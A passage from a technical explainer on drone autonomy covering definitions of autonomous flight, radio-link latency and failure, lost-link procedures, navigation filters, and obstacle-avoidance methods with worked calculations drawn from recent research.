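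The legal test is defensible because an inspector can check whether a drone has an override much more easily than whether it is intelligent enough, and because having a pilot gives the authorities someone to hold responsible. The ICAO circular treated the remote pilot as essential to safe and predictable flight among other aircraft, and excluded fully autonomous operations from its scope.

The test does not always give a clear answer, though. The two ICAO definitions differ because a pilot who could intervene may not do so. A hands-off waypoint flight might therefore count as an autonomous operation under the manual's wording, but it does not under the EU regulation. It is also unclear how much power to intervene is enough. A stop button does nothing once the radio link has failed. On the scale by Kumar and colleagues, a level 4 drone may delay an operator's request to disengage the software,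 so the pilot can intervene only when the software permits it.

### Whether to keep levels at all

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy to describe its systems. The board argued that the levels focus attention on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator work together. It also observed that a machine can be at several levels at once, because a human may handle some functions while the computer handles others.

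The second objection rules out a single level for the whole aircraft, but it doesn't count against the JARUS method, which starts from the same point. The first objection is also weaker against the JARUS levels, because they describe what the human has to do. An assessor can still put navigation at level 3 and write "operator monitors" beside it without checking that the tablet gives the operator enough information to notice a problem. EU Drone Port's summary says that level 3 needs careful design for this reason.

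Newman objects to the word more than to the grading. He considers every task either autonomous or supervised, which makes "supervised autonomy" an oxymoron. In his view, a task is supervised only if someone is watching who can and will step in. It is autonomous if the operator watches but has no controls, or has controls but doesn't watch. He writes that "the developer creates automation, and the user grants autonomy". Complexity is irrelevant to this distinction, so even a modern lift can be autonomous.

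This usefully makes people say who is watching, but it also makes autonomy depend on the operator's behaviour, which causes a problem. If the tower operator falls asleep, the flight becomes autonomous by Newman's test, although nobody decided to trust the drone and nothing about it has changed. Newman also says that autonomy requires the user's agreement, which a sleeping operator has not given, so his two conditions conflict in a case that a safety investigator would care about. Under the EU definition, the flight would remain non-autonomous because the pilot still had the means to intervene.

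Newman's practical advice is closer to JARUS's than his title suggests. He wants users to judge trust one task at a time, and he accepts "levels of automation" as long as "autonomy" refers to the highest one. The AIA, the US aerospace industry's trade association, disagrees with him about the word "autonomy" and describes autonomous aviation as a spectrum of capabilities. Even so, it applies the word to functions on today's airliners that the pilot on board cannot disable. A plane with two pilots can therefore have autonomous functions, so the term must describe individual functions rather than the whole aircraft.

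The best argument for keeping levels is that they help allocate the work. Bloch-Hansen and colleagues assess the roles of the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulator at each level. The FAA uses its categories to help decide how reliable a system must be and what qualifications its pilot needs. ASTM International makes the organisation that flies the aircraft responsible for suitable procedures and training.

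For a low-battery return, the duties of the pilot and the manufacturer depend on whether the pilot has to supervise it and can override it. If the return is supervised, the tablet has to display the energy left and the energy needed, and the pilot has to know what to do when the two get too close. If it needs no supervision, the manufacturer has to show that the drone will detect a dangerous headwind by itself, and the pilot can do something else until the alert sounds. If the pilot cannot override it, the manufacturer also has to handle cases where flying home is the wrong thing to do. A level is a convenient label for these duties, provided that the duties and the conditions are written down next to it.

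Grading each function separately can miss risks that arise when functions interact. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict how they will behave together. For example, an operator may be steering the drone by camera between two wires when the battery reaches its limit. The low-battery return works as designed and turns the drone towards home. The obstacle sensors are not meant to detect thin wires, and the drone flies into one. An assessor grading the two functions separately could have passed both.

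## The radio link and what happens when it fails

An operator needs a working link, usually by radio, to watch, override or rescue a drone. Even a good link delays everything it carries and eventually fails.

### From the lens to the motors

Suppose a branch appears in front of a drone whose pilot is flying by video. The camera captures a frame, an encoder compresses it, and the radio sends it to the ground, where a decoder unpacks it and a screen displays it. The pilot sees the branch and moves a stick, the command travels back to the drone, and the motors tilt the aircraft. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review written for road vehicles, breaks this loop into much the same stages. It leaves out the time spent processing commands, which is negligible next to the time spent on video.

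Most of the delay in a drone's radio link comes from the electronics at either end and from any network in between. Distance adds almost no delay. Radio waves travel 3 km in 10 microseconds, while a camera that takes 30 pictures a second has 33 milliseconds (ms) between pictures.

Analogue video has little delay because the camera transmits each line of the picture as it reads it, without compression. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (Cherpillod, Mintchev and Floreano, 2017) describes a system that needed a quick link so that people could steer a quadcopter with their hands as if they were birds. Its analogue camera and goggles had a delay of 48 ms, and the paper lists 162 to 263 ms for consumer drones with digital video. Digital racing equipment may have caught up since then. *FpV latency tests*, a post on a drone retailer's forum, gives 11 to 19 ms for the quickest goggles.

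Wi-Fi and mobile networks vary more. *AirSwarm* (2025) timed a small Wi-Fi drone hovering 10 metres away, and the survey *UAV Immersive Video Streaming* (2023) gives command delays for several networks. In *ReDrone5G* (2026), Mehmood, Ho and colleagues flew the same equipment on a public 5G network in Türkiye and a private one in Norway.

| Link | Average video delay | Average command delay | Source |
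|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue, with goggles | 48 ms | | Cherpillod and colleagues |
| Consumer digital | 162–263 ms | | Cherpillod and colleagues |
| Wi-Fi at 10 m | 175 ms | 26 ms | *AirSwarm* |
| 4G | | 138 ms | *UAV Immersive Video Streaming* |
| Public 5G | 77.5 ms | 98 ms there and back | Mehmood and colleagues |
| Private 5G | 43 ms | 67.5 ms there and back | Mehmood and colleagues |

Private 5G is not necessarily faster than analogue video, because Mehmood and colleagues may have timed each frame only from when it reached the drone's software, which would leave out the camera's delay. Averages also hide the longest delays. On the public network, the slowest 5% of command round trips took 150 ms or more and the slowest 1% took at least 175 ms, although the drone was never more than 100 metres away.

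The pilot is often the slowest part of the loop. Ericsson (2020) puts a typical human reaction at 200 to 250 ms, assumes 150 ms for a skilled racing pilot, and arrives at 200 ms for the racer and the control loop together. A drone flying at 15 metres per second then covers

15 m/s × 0.2 s = 3 m

before any correction begins. An ordinary pilot using the public 5G network would need about 78 ms for the picture, 225 ms to react and 49 ms for the command, or 350 ms in all, by which time the drone has flown more than 5 metres. With the slowest consumer video in the table and a quick command link, it is nearly 8 metres. The drone still has to tilt and brake after that.

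### What delay does to a pilot

A pilot who sees the drone drifting right pushes the stick left. If the video arrives late, the drone still seems to be drifting after the correction, so the pilot pushes harder and the drone overshoots. If the drone swings left and right once every 0.8 seconds and the corrections arrive 0.4 seconds late, they are half a cycle behind, and each one pushes the drone in the direction it is already going.

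Brodņevs's 2021 doctoral thesis from Riga, *Analysis of the Performance of Cellular Mobile Networks for the Remote-Control Systems*, derived limits for the two-way delay from earlier standards and experiments. For a typical pilot, the delay should be no more than 150 ms, and it must be no more than 200 ms for the aircraft to avoid oscillations without help from software. For an experienced pilot, the delay should be no more than 310 ms, but 400 ms is acceptable.

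In experiments, the delay at which performance suffers has varied with the task. Zingale and Taylor (2015), in *Effect of Control Latency on Unmanned Aircraft Systems During Critical Phases*, had 11 unmanned aircraft pilots take off and land in a simulator with little automation, half the time in a crosswind. The delay between input and visible response was 180, 494, 750 or 1,026 ms. Handling and accuracy got worse as the delay grew, and delays above 494 ms clearly harmed performance. For people steering a ground robot, *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found the first significant loss of speed and accuracy between 200 and 300 ms.

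*The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (Zhao, Allison and colleagues, 2018) seems at first to show that people can cope with much more delay. Nine people wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a simulated quadcopter by tilting their heads. (A tenth felt sick after training and withdrew.) The course had 100 square gates, each 2 metres wide and 5 metres from the next. Everyone flew it on five days, with a different delay each day, from 0.2 to 1.0 seconds. Longer delays made people slower but had no significant effect on collisions, missed gates or sickness, and practice mattered more than delay.

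But the delay was in how the aircraft tilted, not in the link. The simulation used the equation

rate of tilt = k × (commanded tilt − actual tilt)

so the quadcopter began to respond at once and approached the commanded angle gradually. In the "1.0 second" condition k was 6.5 per second, which gives 90% of the tilt after about 0.35 seconds. With a one-second link delay, nothing at all would happen for a full second. A sluggish aircraft also takes longer to finish a course however well someone flies it, and nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect on collisions.

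Short delays may still be tiring. Singh (2025), in *Cognitive and Performance Effects of Latency and Sensitivity in Drone Control*, recorded the brain activity of nine drone pilots in a racing simulator at delays of 10, 50 and 100 ms. As the delay increased, stress rose and attention fell, most of all in novices. The sizes of these effects are doubtful, because the paper gives the rise in novices' stress at 100 ms as 20 to 25% in the text but 11 to 18% in the table.

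Operators who face a long delay tend to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then make another. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* traces this "move and wait" strategy to experiments in the 1960s, and cites others in which people could barely adapt to delays as short as 0.3 seconds. The strategy works in position hold but not in Acro mode, where the drone keeps accelerating while the pilot waits. A higher-level instruction, such as to fly to the next tower, can arrive a second late without harm.

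### Why links weaken

In open space, a radio signal loses three quarters of its power each time the distance doubles. Obstacles weaken it further. The link needs clear space around the straight line between the antennas, and at 2.4 GHz over 3 km this space should be about 10 metres in radius at the midpoint. A row of trees just below the line can therefore weaken the signal without blocking the view.

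Obstacles often block a small drone's radio signal because the drone flies low. Brodņevs puts the usual legal ceiling at 120 metres, or 50 metres in some populated areas. Lower radio frequencies get past obstacles better but have less bandwidth for video. Cherpillod and colleagues found that their quickest command radio, a Wi-Fi module with a round trip of 56.5 ms, was out of range at 100 metres. They chose a slower 915 MHz radio, which lost 2% of its data packets in the open at that distance and kept working behind obstacles that cut off a competing radio.

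On a mobile network, a drone can lose its connection by flying too high. The antennas point down towards people on the ground, and a drone high above the rooftops is in view of many base stations whose signals interfere with one another. Brodņevs's drone lost its 4G service at 130 metres and regained it only after descending to 90 metres, although the measured signal had been strong enough up to 200 metres. This was one operator's network at one site, so the heights will differ elsewhere.

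Many drones also use licence-free frequencies that they share with Wi-Fi, and mobile networks slow down when many people use them. Video suffers first because it needs the most capacity. On the public network Mehmood and colleagues used, video averaged 5.6 megabits per second against a target of 10, while the flight data needed only 0.05 and got 0.08. A pilot can therefore have a good command link but a picture too poor to fly by.

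Jamming is deliberate interference. In open space, with similar antennas, the jammer's strength at the receiver relative to the operator's is

(jammer power ÷ operator power) × (operator distance ÷ jammer distance)²

If a drone's operator is 3 km away and a jammer transmitting with equal power is 300 metres away, the jamming signal reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the operator's. Many command radios hop between frequencies, so whoever is jamming must either spread power over all of them or guess the right one.

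The jammer's position also determines what fails. The drone receives the commands, so a jammer near it can block them while the pilot still gets clear video. A jammer near the pilot, who receives the video, blocks that instead. In war, jamming is one reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a link.

### Ways to keep a human connected

A relay on a mast or a second drone can pass signals over a hill. It adds little or no weight to the first drone, but every relay adds some delay and is another thing that can fail. A flying relay can also run out of battery.

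A mobile modem weighs little and works wherever there is coverage, so range depends on the network instead of the operator's antenna. The problem is reliability. Using measurements from a car and assuming a good signal, Brodņevs estimated that only 25% of one Latvian operator's 4G cells would keep 99.9% of command round trips under 150 ms, the limit for a typical pilot. An experienced pilot can accept 400 ms, and 97% of the cells would meet that limit for the same share of round trips. *Analyzing real-time video delivery over cellular networks for remote piloting aerial vehicles* (2022) reports that video latency over commercial networks stayed below 300 ms for up to about 95% of flight time.

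A drone's link is much more reliable over two mobile networks than over one. *Multipath Transport Analysis over Cellular and LEO Access for Aerial Vehicles*, by Baltaci, Chavali and colleagues, cites drone flights in which one mobile operator gave 97.6% reliability and two gave 99.9%. If the failures were independent, two such links would fail together 0.024 × 0.024 of the time, or about 0.06%, which is consistent with the reported 99.9%. Over a 12-minute flight to the tower, the second network would cut the expected time without a link from 17 seconds to less than one. *Enabling Reliable UAV Control by Utilizing Multiple Protocols and Paths* applies the same approach to command packets, sending copies by several routes, because one control mode needs a packet at least every 500 ms.

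Satellite links work where there is no mobile coverage, but they add weight and often delay. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, 36,000 km up, takes at least 240 ms to reach the other end. For larger unmanned aircraft, Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues (2022) used estimated one-way voice delays of 400 ms over ground-based control links, 900 ms over satellite links and 2,000 ms over long satellite links. Links through low-orbit satellites have much less delay. Baltaci and colleagues reached 99.999% reliability by sending everything over both a mobile network and Starlink, but they used an emulator, partly because small drones can barely carry the terminals. The Starlink Mini terminal weighs about 1.1 kg, more than the whole tower drone.

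Some drones use a fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies, and the fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Russian and Ukrainian forces have used such drones since 2024 because radio jamming does not affect the link and the drone emits no radio signal for the enemy to detect. The fibre is commonly 10 to 20 km long, and light takes only 0.05 ms to travel along 10 km of it.

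The fibre adds weight and restricts the drone's movement. A coated fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre, so 10 km adds 0.7 kg, not counting the spool. The fibre can snag on a branch, break in a sharp turn or catch in a propeller. The spool doesn't wind it back in, which hardly matters for a one-way attack. But the tower drone would need about 6 km of fibre to get there and back, which would add more than 0.4 kg to a 1 kg aircraft and leave fibre draped around a power line.

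### When the link is gone

If the link fails anyway, the autopilot follows a procedure that someone chose before take-off. With PX4's usual settings, a drone that loses its pilot's stick signals does the following:

1. It waits half a second before treating the signals as lost. For the separate link to a ground station, the wait is ten seconds.
2. It holds its position for five seconds in case the link comes back.
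3. It climbs to a set height, 60 metres above home by default, and flies straight back to the take-off point.
4. It descends and lands.

The operator can also tell it beforehand to keep holding, or to land where it is.

The longer the timeout, the farther a drone flies before it responds to a lost link. At 15 metres per second, it travels 7.5 metres in half a second and 150 metres in ten seconds. But with a very short timeout, every brief dropout triggers the emergency response, and a drone that repeatedly abandons its work and turns round creates other risks.

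Holding helps if the interruption is brief. But if a hill is blocking the signal, the drone could hover there until the battery is nearly empty and then have to land wherever it is. Landing immediately uses the least energy and keeps the drone close to where it was last seen, but there could be a road, a river or a person below.

Returning home is a common choice because it usually recovers the aircraft, but it depends on what the operator set or assumed before the flight. ArduPilot's default return height is 15 metres, which is lower than many trees and most transmission towers. A greater height does not help if the drone is under a bridge or power lines when it starts to climb. The home position can also be wrong, either because the autopilot recorded it before the satellite fix had settled or because the drone took off from something that has since moved, such as a boat. A boat drifting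 at one metre per second moves 600 metres in ten minutes.

The tower drone may also run out of battery on the way home if the link fails late in the inspection. Its flight back, into the wind, takes three times as long as its flight out. The climb uses extra energy, and the wind is usually stronger higher up.

The worst case is losing satellite navigation at the same time as the radio link. A jammer can block both, and navigation signals are easy to jam because they come from satellites 20,000 km away and are extremely faint. Unless the drone has another way to find its position, it can only descend while it drifts. Coming down from 60 metres at one metre per second in a wind of 5 metres per second, it could land up to 300 metres from where it began descending.

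Nobody is piloting the aircraft during any of this. Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues conclude in *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, a NASA paper about larger aircraft, that an aircraft whose link fails becomes autonomous by necessity and must be able to operate safely by itself. Shively (2017), a NASA researcher, pointed out in the working paper *Autonomy and Automation* that ICAO's manual excludes autonomous operations, which by its own definition include every flight with a lost link, yet discusses lost links in six chapters. Shively proposed calling software that follows preset rules "automated" whether or not the link works. The term suits a fixed return procedure, even though no one is controlling the aircraft while it runs.

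Every remotely piloted drone therefore needs some ability to fly itself, and how much depends on where it flies. A racing drone on a closed course needs almost none. By default, Betaflight cuts the motors when the signal is lost, because a drone that falls inside the course is less dangerous than one that flies off. The tower drone might fall onto live wires or a passer-by, so it has to track its position, keep enough charge to get home and avoid obstacles on the way. If a jammer caused the failure, it has to do this without satellite navigation.

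## How a drone locates itself and avoids collisions

An autonomous drone finds its position and a clear path with the equipment on board, whether or not its radio link is working. Mishra and Palanisamy (2023), in *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, divide the job into sensing, perceiving, planning and acting. On a drone that builds a map as it flies, the chain looks like this:

| Stage | Input | Output | Typical rate per second | Typical failure |
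|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensing | The aircraft's motion | Acceleration and rotation | 200 | Small errors that add up |
| State estimation | Inertial readings, plus satellites, cameras or lidar | Position, speed and attitude | 200, with 10 to 20 camera or lidar corrections | Drift, or sudden loss of tracking |
| Mapping | Measured distances and the estimated position | Free and occupied space | 10 with lidar | Missing wires, phantom obstacles |
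| Planning | The map and a goal | A trajectory | Up to 100 | No path found in time |
| Control | The trajectory and the estimated state | Tilt or rotation, and thrust | 100 or more | The aircraft can't follow the trajectory |

A lidar is a laser scanner that measures distances. The camera and inertial rates are those *LEVIO* (2026) describes as typical, and the other rates come from research drones described below. An error at one stage passes to the next, so if a wire is missing from the map, the planner can choose a path that runs into it.

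### Predicting and correcting

To get a position from inertial sensors, software adds up the accelerations to find the speed, then adds up the speeds to find the distance. The errors add up too, so a constant acceleration error b becomes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.05 metres per second squared, the position is 2.5 metres out after ten seconds and 90 metres out after a minute. An error of one degree in the estimated tilt makes the software count a little of gravity as sideways acceleration, which puts the position 8.6 metres out after ten seconds.

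Satellite positions don't drift like this, but they are often off by a few metres and arrive only a few times a second. Trees and buildings can block the signals or reflect them. Reflected signals arrive late, which shifts the calculated position. In *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system*, Karhunen, Hakala and colleagues (2025) call satellite positioning unreliable under forest canopy for these reasons. Someone can also jam the signals or transmit false ones (spoofing).

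Autopilots combine the two sources with a Kalman filter, which predicts the aircraft's state from the inertial readings and then corrects the prediction with other measurements. Suppose a drone was 50 metres along its route a second ago and is flying at 10 metres per second. The filter predicts that it is now at 60 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. A satellite reading puts it at 63 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading, by a fraction K that depends on the squares of the two errors:

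K = 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

new estimate = 60 + 0.2 × (63 − 60) = 60.6 m

The typical error of the new estimate is √(0.8 × 1²), or about 0.9 metres, which is smaller than the error of either source alone. If the prediction's error had grown to 6 metres after a while without a satellite fix, K would be 36/40, or 0.9, and the estimate would be 62.7 metres.

A real filter does this for many quantities at once. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* lists 22. Those in PX4 include wind speed, terrain height and constant sensor errors. If the satellite readings keep falling on the same side of the prediction, the filter can attribute the difference to a sensor error and subtract it from then on. Measurements arrive with different delays, so PX4 stores them in a queue and runs the filter slightly behind real time, which lets it match each measurement to the time it was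 taken.

Filters can also discard readings that are too far from the prediction. In the example, a disagreement of about √(1² + 2²), or 2.2 metres, is normal, so the filter can reject a false signal that suddenly moves the reading by 40 metres. A spoofer who starts at the drone's true position and shifts the reported position by half a metre per second is much harder to detect, because each step looks like ordinary error.

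### Flying without satellites

Cameras are a lightweight way to correct inertial drift when there is no satellite fix. In visual-inertial odometry, software tracks distinctive points, such as the corners of a window frame, from one image to the next and calculates the camera's motion from how the points shift. The inertial sensors measure motion between images. They also supply the scale, since a single camera produces the same pictures when it moves 1 metre past a small object as when it moves 10 metres past an object ten times as large and ten times as far away.

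This works very well in a well-lit room full of objects. On EuRoC, a standard set of recordings from an indoor drone, *OTPL-VIO* (2026) reports an average position error of 8 cm, compared with 11 cm for the best competing method. On recordings with few distinctive points, some methods in the comparison lost track or drifted badly.

Darkness and blank walls give the software too few points to follow. Over water, the points are ripples and reflections, which themselves move. Fast rotation blurs the image. A camera turning at 200 degrees per second sweeps through 2 degrees during a 10-millisecond exposure, which smears each point over about 14 pixels in an image 640 pixels and 90 degrees wide. *ASPIRE-VINS* (2026) includes glass walls and the abrupt change of light on leaving a building among its difficult test cases. According to *Benchmarking Visual-Inertial Odometry in Subterranean Environments*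 (2026), such conditions can cause the software to lose track or corrupt its map, and researchers rarely measure how much worse these problems become when the camera's calibration has shifted since the last check.

In *Not Losing Your Way*, D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026) had a drone make its own landmarks. When the images contained too little information, it dropped markers on the ground or touched a wall to leave a mark. In 900 simulated runs, the position estimate diverged less often when the drone made marks or flew more slowly. In a real corridor, the full method cut the position error by about 35%. But there were only five runs per configuration, and the drone never had to depend on its own estimate because an external motion-capture system supplied the position for flight control.

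A lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but it needs varied shapes around it and can lose track of its position in a long, smooth tunnel. In two earlier piloted flights through a forest, the position estimate from the lidar software that Karhunen and colleagues used was off by 0.19 metres after 150 metres and by 0.08 metres after 420 metres. At the higher of those error rates, the tower drone's estimate would be off by nearly 4 metres after 3 km. The drone could still avoid a tree, because the map of nearby obstacles shifts with the position estimate, but it might miss a small landing pad.

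A drone can track its horizontal position well and still misjudge its height. Two of Karhunen and colleagues' flights ended at estimated heights of 1.00 and 0.98 metres, yet photographs showed one drone about 30 cm higher than the other. On sloping ground, the software had started with a wrong estimate of the direction of gravity. The fix was to calculate that direction by averaging 200 inertial readings before take-off.

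### From distances to a path

A drone with two cameras side by side finds depth from how far an object shifts between the two images:

depth = focal length × camera spacing / shift

If two cameras with a focal length of 400 pixels are 5 cm apart, an object 5 metres away shifts by 4 pixels between their images, and one 10 metres away shifts by 2. An error of half a pixel changes the depth estimate by roughly 0.6 metres at 5 metres and 2.5 metres at 10 metres. Errors grow with the square of the distance, which helps explain why *LOONG* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the useful range of visual sensing on small drones at typically less than 5 metres.

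Lidar reaches much farther. The model on Karhunen and colleagues' 1.9 kg quadcopter weighs 265 grams and measures 200,000 points a second. It scans all the way around the drone, from 52 degrees above the horizon to 7 degrees below it, so it can't detect what is directly underneath.

Their software marks obstacles on a grid of small cubes, and a cube becomes free again if the lidar hits nothing in it for three seconds. The A* search algorithm finds the shortest path through the free cubes, keeping 0.4 metres away from obstacles. The software then builds an obstacle-free corridor of simple shapes around the path. A controller calculates how to follow the path within the corridor for the next 1.5 seconds and sends tilt commands to PX4.

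The researchers first flew published software almost unchanged, in a forest in Helsinki. Many flights failed because the stages interacted badly:

- Each new search could send the shortest path round the other side of a tree. The drone zigzagged on the spot, once for about six minutes.
- When the drone drifted inside the 0.4-metre margin, the software treated it as already inside the tree. The controller then had no valid solution and repeated its last command, which could steer the drone into the real trunk.
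- A calculation sometimes produced "not a number" instead of a corridor corner. The controller passed this on, and PX4 stopped the motors.
- The propellers blew up leaves, which the lidar registered as obstacles all around the aircraft.

The researchers made new paths stay close to old ones and had the drone stop when it received invalid numbers. On 60-metre flights at a target speed of 1 metre per second, successful flights rose from 10 to 12 out of 15 in a medium-density forest and from 6 to 15 out of 15 in a dense one. Leaves caused all three remaining failures in the medium forest, which is why the drone did better in the dense forest. At 2 metres per second, the improved drone completed 12 of 15 flights in the medium forest but only 5 of 15 in the dense one.

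Guan and colleagues used the same model of lidar to fly much faster. Their 1.5 kg drone also builds a map, searches it for a path with A* and surrounds the path with a corridor, but a single calculation then handles both detailed planning and control, 100 times a second. It plans 0.6 seconds ahead and requires only the first 0.3 seconds of the trajectory to stay in the corridor. With this setting, the drone succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on a simulated course. When the whole 0.6 seconds had to stay inside, it flew more slowly and succeeded in only 5, because a newly detected obstacle could suddenly make the corridor too short. Without a rule to carry over part of the previous trajectory, it succeeded in only 2, which supports the Helsinki finding that a planner shouldn't keep changing its plan.

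### Images straight to commands

A neural network can replace the map and the planner. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, trained one by trial and error on 1,000 simulated quadcopters at a time. The network takes a 100-by-60-pixel depth image, along with the drone's speed, attitude, previous command and direction to the goal. It outputs a thrust and a tilt 100 times a second, and PX4 stabilises the drone.

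During training, the network earned rewards for progress toward the goal along the shortest obstacle-free route, because rewarding straight-line progress would have led it into dead ends. The network does not have this route in flight. A separate safety filter checks each command against the nearest obstacle point and, if necessary, changes the command as little as possible to keep the drone at a safe distance. This takes about 0.09 milliseconds. In complex simulated tests, the filter changed the command on 13% of control steps.

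| | Guan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Map, corridor and optimising controller | Neural network with a safety filter |
| Main sensor | Lidar | Depth camera |
| Real indoor tests | 18-metre flights through obstacles from ten starting points | 15-metre course with four levels of clutter, ten flights per level and speed |
| Speed | Peak of 18 m/s | Targets of 3, 5 and 7 m/s |
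| Real success | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 at every speed in the two easier layouts; 9 and 8 of 10 at 7 m/s in the two hardest |
| Simulated success | In dense forest, 10 of 10 with a limit of 8 m/s and 6 of 10 with a limit of 25 m/s | 97% at 3 m/s, falling to 57% at 9 m/s |

Zhang and colleagues also flew a drone more than 35 metres through an outdoor forest at an average of 7 metres per second. The filter's output is "provably safe", in their words, only for obstacles that the camera has detected and movements that the drone can make. The success rate at 9 metres per second was 57%, which shows that these conditions often don't hold at that speed.

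In their simulations, an older mapping planner succeeded in 71% of runs at 3 metres per second but less than 1% at 5 metres per second. They attribute the drop to the time it takes to map and replan. Guan and colleagues' results suggest that this weakness is specific to that planner rather than to maps in general, since their calculations take less than 10 milliseconds. But their drone needs a lidar and a laptop-class processor, which also draws power from the battery. The two teams used different sensors and obstacles, so the table doesn't show which method is better.

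Other networks have flown drones at speeds similar to those of Zhang and colleagues' network. The network in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) also bypasses the tilt loop and commands rotation rates directly, and its drone reached 7.5 metres per second outdoors. *TransNav* (2026) feeds lidar data to a network that needs only 5 milliseconds per decision on a small onboard computer, and its drone reached 6 metres per second.

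A network without a map has trouble backtracking. The drone in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) made 20 real flights, 589 metres in all, without a collision, but in simulation it struggled to retrace its path in maze-like places such as a mine. Networks are also harder to repair. Karhunen and colleagues could trace a crash to one bad number in one stage, whereas a network has no such intermediate steps to inspect. Mishra and Palanisamy, who favour separate stages, raise the concern that networks only interpolate between their training examples, so the training has to cover every unusual situation. However, Zhang and colleagues' network, trained only among fixed obstacles, avoided a slowly moving one in all ten real flights.

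### How fast is safe

If an obstacle appears at the limit of the drone's sensing range d, the drone must be able to stop within that distance. It first travels v × t while the system reacts, where v is the speed and t the reaction time. It then brakes at a rate a, which takes a further v²/(2a). The highest safe speed uses up the whole range:

vt + v²/(2a) = d

Solving this for v gives

v = a × (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

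A drone that can detect obstacles 10 metres away and brake at 5 metres per second squared can fly safely at up to about 9.5 metres per second if it reacts in 0.1 seconds, but only 6.2 if it takes a full second. The table shows the same calculation for the 5-metre range that Guan and colleagues give for cameras and for a lidar with a 70-metre range.

| Sensing range | Safe speed with t = 0.1 s | Safe speed with t = 1 s |
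|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 6.6 m/s | 3.7 m/s |
| 10 m | 9.5 m/s | 6.2 m/s |
| 70 m | 26.0 m/s | 21.9 m/s |

A quick reaction matters most when the range is short. The extra 0.9 seconds reduces the safe speed by 44% at 5 metres but by only 16% at 70 metres.

A drone's reaction time includes sensing, computing and starting to brake, so a drone whose network decides in 5 milliseconds takes longer than that to react. A lidar that completes ten scans a second can add up to 0.1 seconds, and the drone still has to tilt back before it slows down. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) reports that lidar tracking and trajectory planning average less than 20 milliseconds on a small onboard computer, so waiting for data can easily take longer than processing it.

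Braking at 5 metres per second squared requires a lean of about 27 degrees. Guan and colleagues' drone, which has racing motors, leaned about 75 degrees. It reached 18 metres per second in 1.2 seconds and finished its 20-metre flight 0.9 seconds later, so if it stopped there, it braked at about 20 metres per second squared on average. At that rate, a drone flying at 18 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds can stop within a sensing range of 10 metres. However, leaning back to brake hard points a fixed forward camera at the sky.

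A drone can often swerve instead of stopping. Moving half a metre sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.45 seconds. If the drone detects obstacles 10 metres away and reacts in 0.1 seconds, it could dodge a pole at up to 18 metres per second, but at that speed it could not stop before hitting a wall.

Some planners enforce a version of the stopping rule. SUPER, a 1.5 kg lidar drone from the University of Hong Kong, always plans two trajectories, a fast one through space it hasn't yet mapped and a safe one that stays in space it knows to be clear (HKU, 2025). If no new fast trajectory is ready in time, it takes the safe one. *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (2025), the paper on SUPER, reports speeds above 20 metres per second and a failure rate 35.9 times lower than other methods.

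Such figures depend heavily on the surroundings. Karhunen and colleagues note that all eight of SUPER's forest flights succeeded, but that they took place in mostly open space and among widely spaced trees. In Guan and colleagues' simulated dense forest, SUPER succeeded in 4 of 10 runs at its high-speed setting and all 10 at its slower one.

### Wires, glass, gusts, people and smoke

The formula assumes that the sensor detects the obstacle at distance d, but a thin wire may not show up until the drone is much closer. If a depth image is 100 pixels and 87 degrees wide, each pixel covers about 7.6 cm at a distance of 5 metres, so a 1 cm wire fills only a small part of a pixel, and averaging can erase it. One remedy is to keep the nearest distance in each block of pixels when shrinking the image. Stereo cameras also have trouble with a wire that runs parallel to the line between them, because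 every part of the wire looks the same and the software can't tell how far it has shifted between the two images.

Lidar detects thin wires better, though the gaps between its points are large. At ten scans a second, the Helsinki lidar records 20,000 points per scan, or about one per square degree. A 1 cm wire 10 metres away is 0.06 degrees thick, so each scan puts an average of one point on every 17 degrees or so of its length. The software has to combine several scans to recognise a line. In *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a lidar drone limited to 2 metres per second avoided 10 mm wires that a commercial camera drone had failed to avoid in an earlier study. HKU says that SUPER can avoid 2.5 mm wires. These results are encouraging for tower inspection, but neither gives the failure rate for a drone flying beside a real power line in wind.

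Glass is difficult to detect with either cameras or laser sensors. A camera mostly records what is behind the glass or reflected in it, and a laser beam may pass through or bounce off at an angle, so the map shows free space where there is a window.

Gusts push a drone off an obstacle-free path. A sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared for half a second moves it 25 cm, which uses up most of a 40 cm margin, and leaves it moving sideways at 1 metre per second. Karhunen and colleagues flew only in calm conditions, so their success rates are weak evidence of how a drone would perform on windy days.

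If someone walks towards the drone at 1.4 metres per second while it brakes, the safe speed in the 10-metre example falls from 9.5 to about 8.2 metres per second. The obstacle in Zhang and colleagues' ten real flights moved at only 0.5 metres per second, about a third of walking pace. In simulations with many moving obstacles, their success rate was 64%, and most failures came from obstacles that approached outside the camera's view. All-round lidar helps detect such obstacles. The drone in *OmniRisk* (2026) dodged balls and toys thrown at it, with closing speeds of up to 15 metres per second. It had most trouble with a foam basketball that reflected little laser light, but still avoided it in 86% of indoor trials and 82% of outdoor ones.

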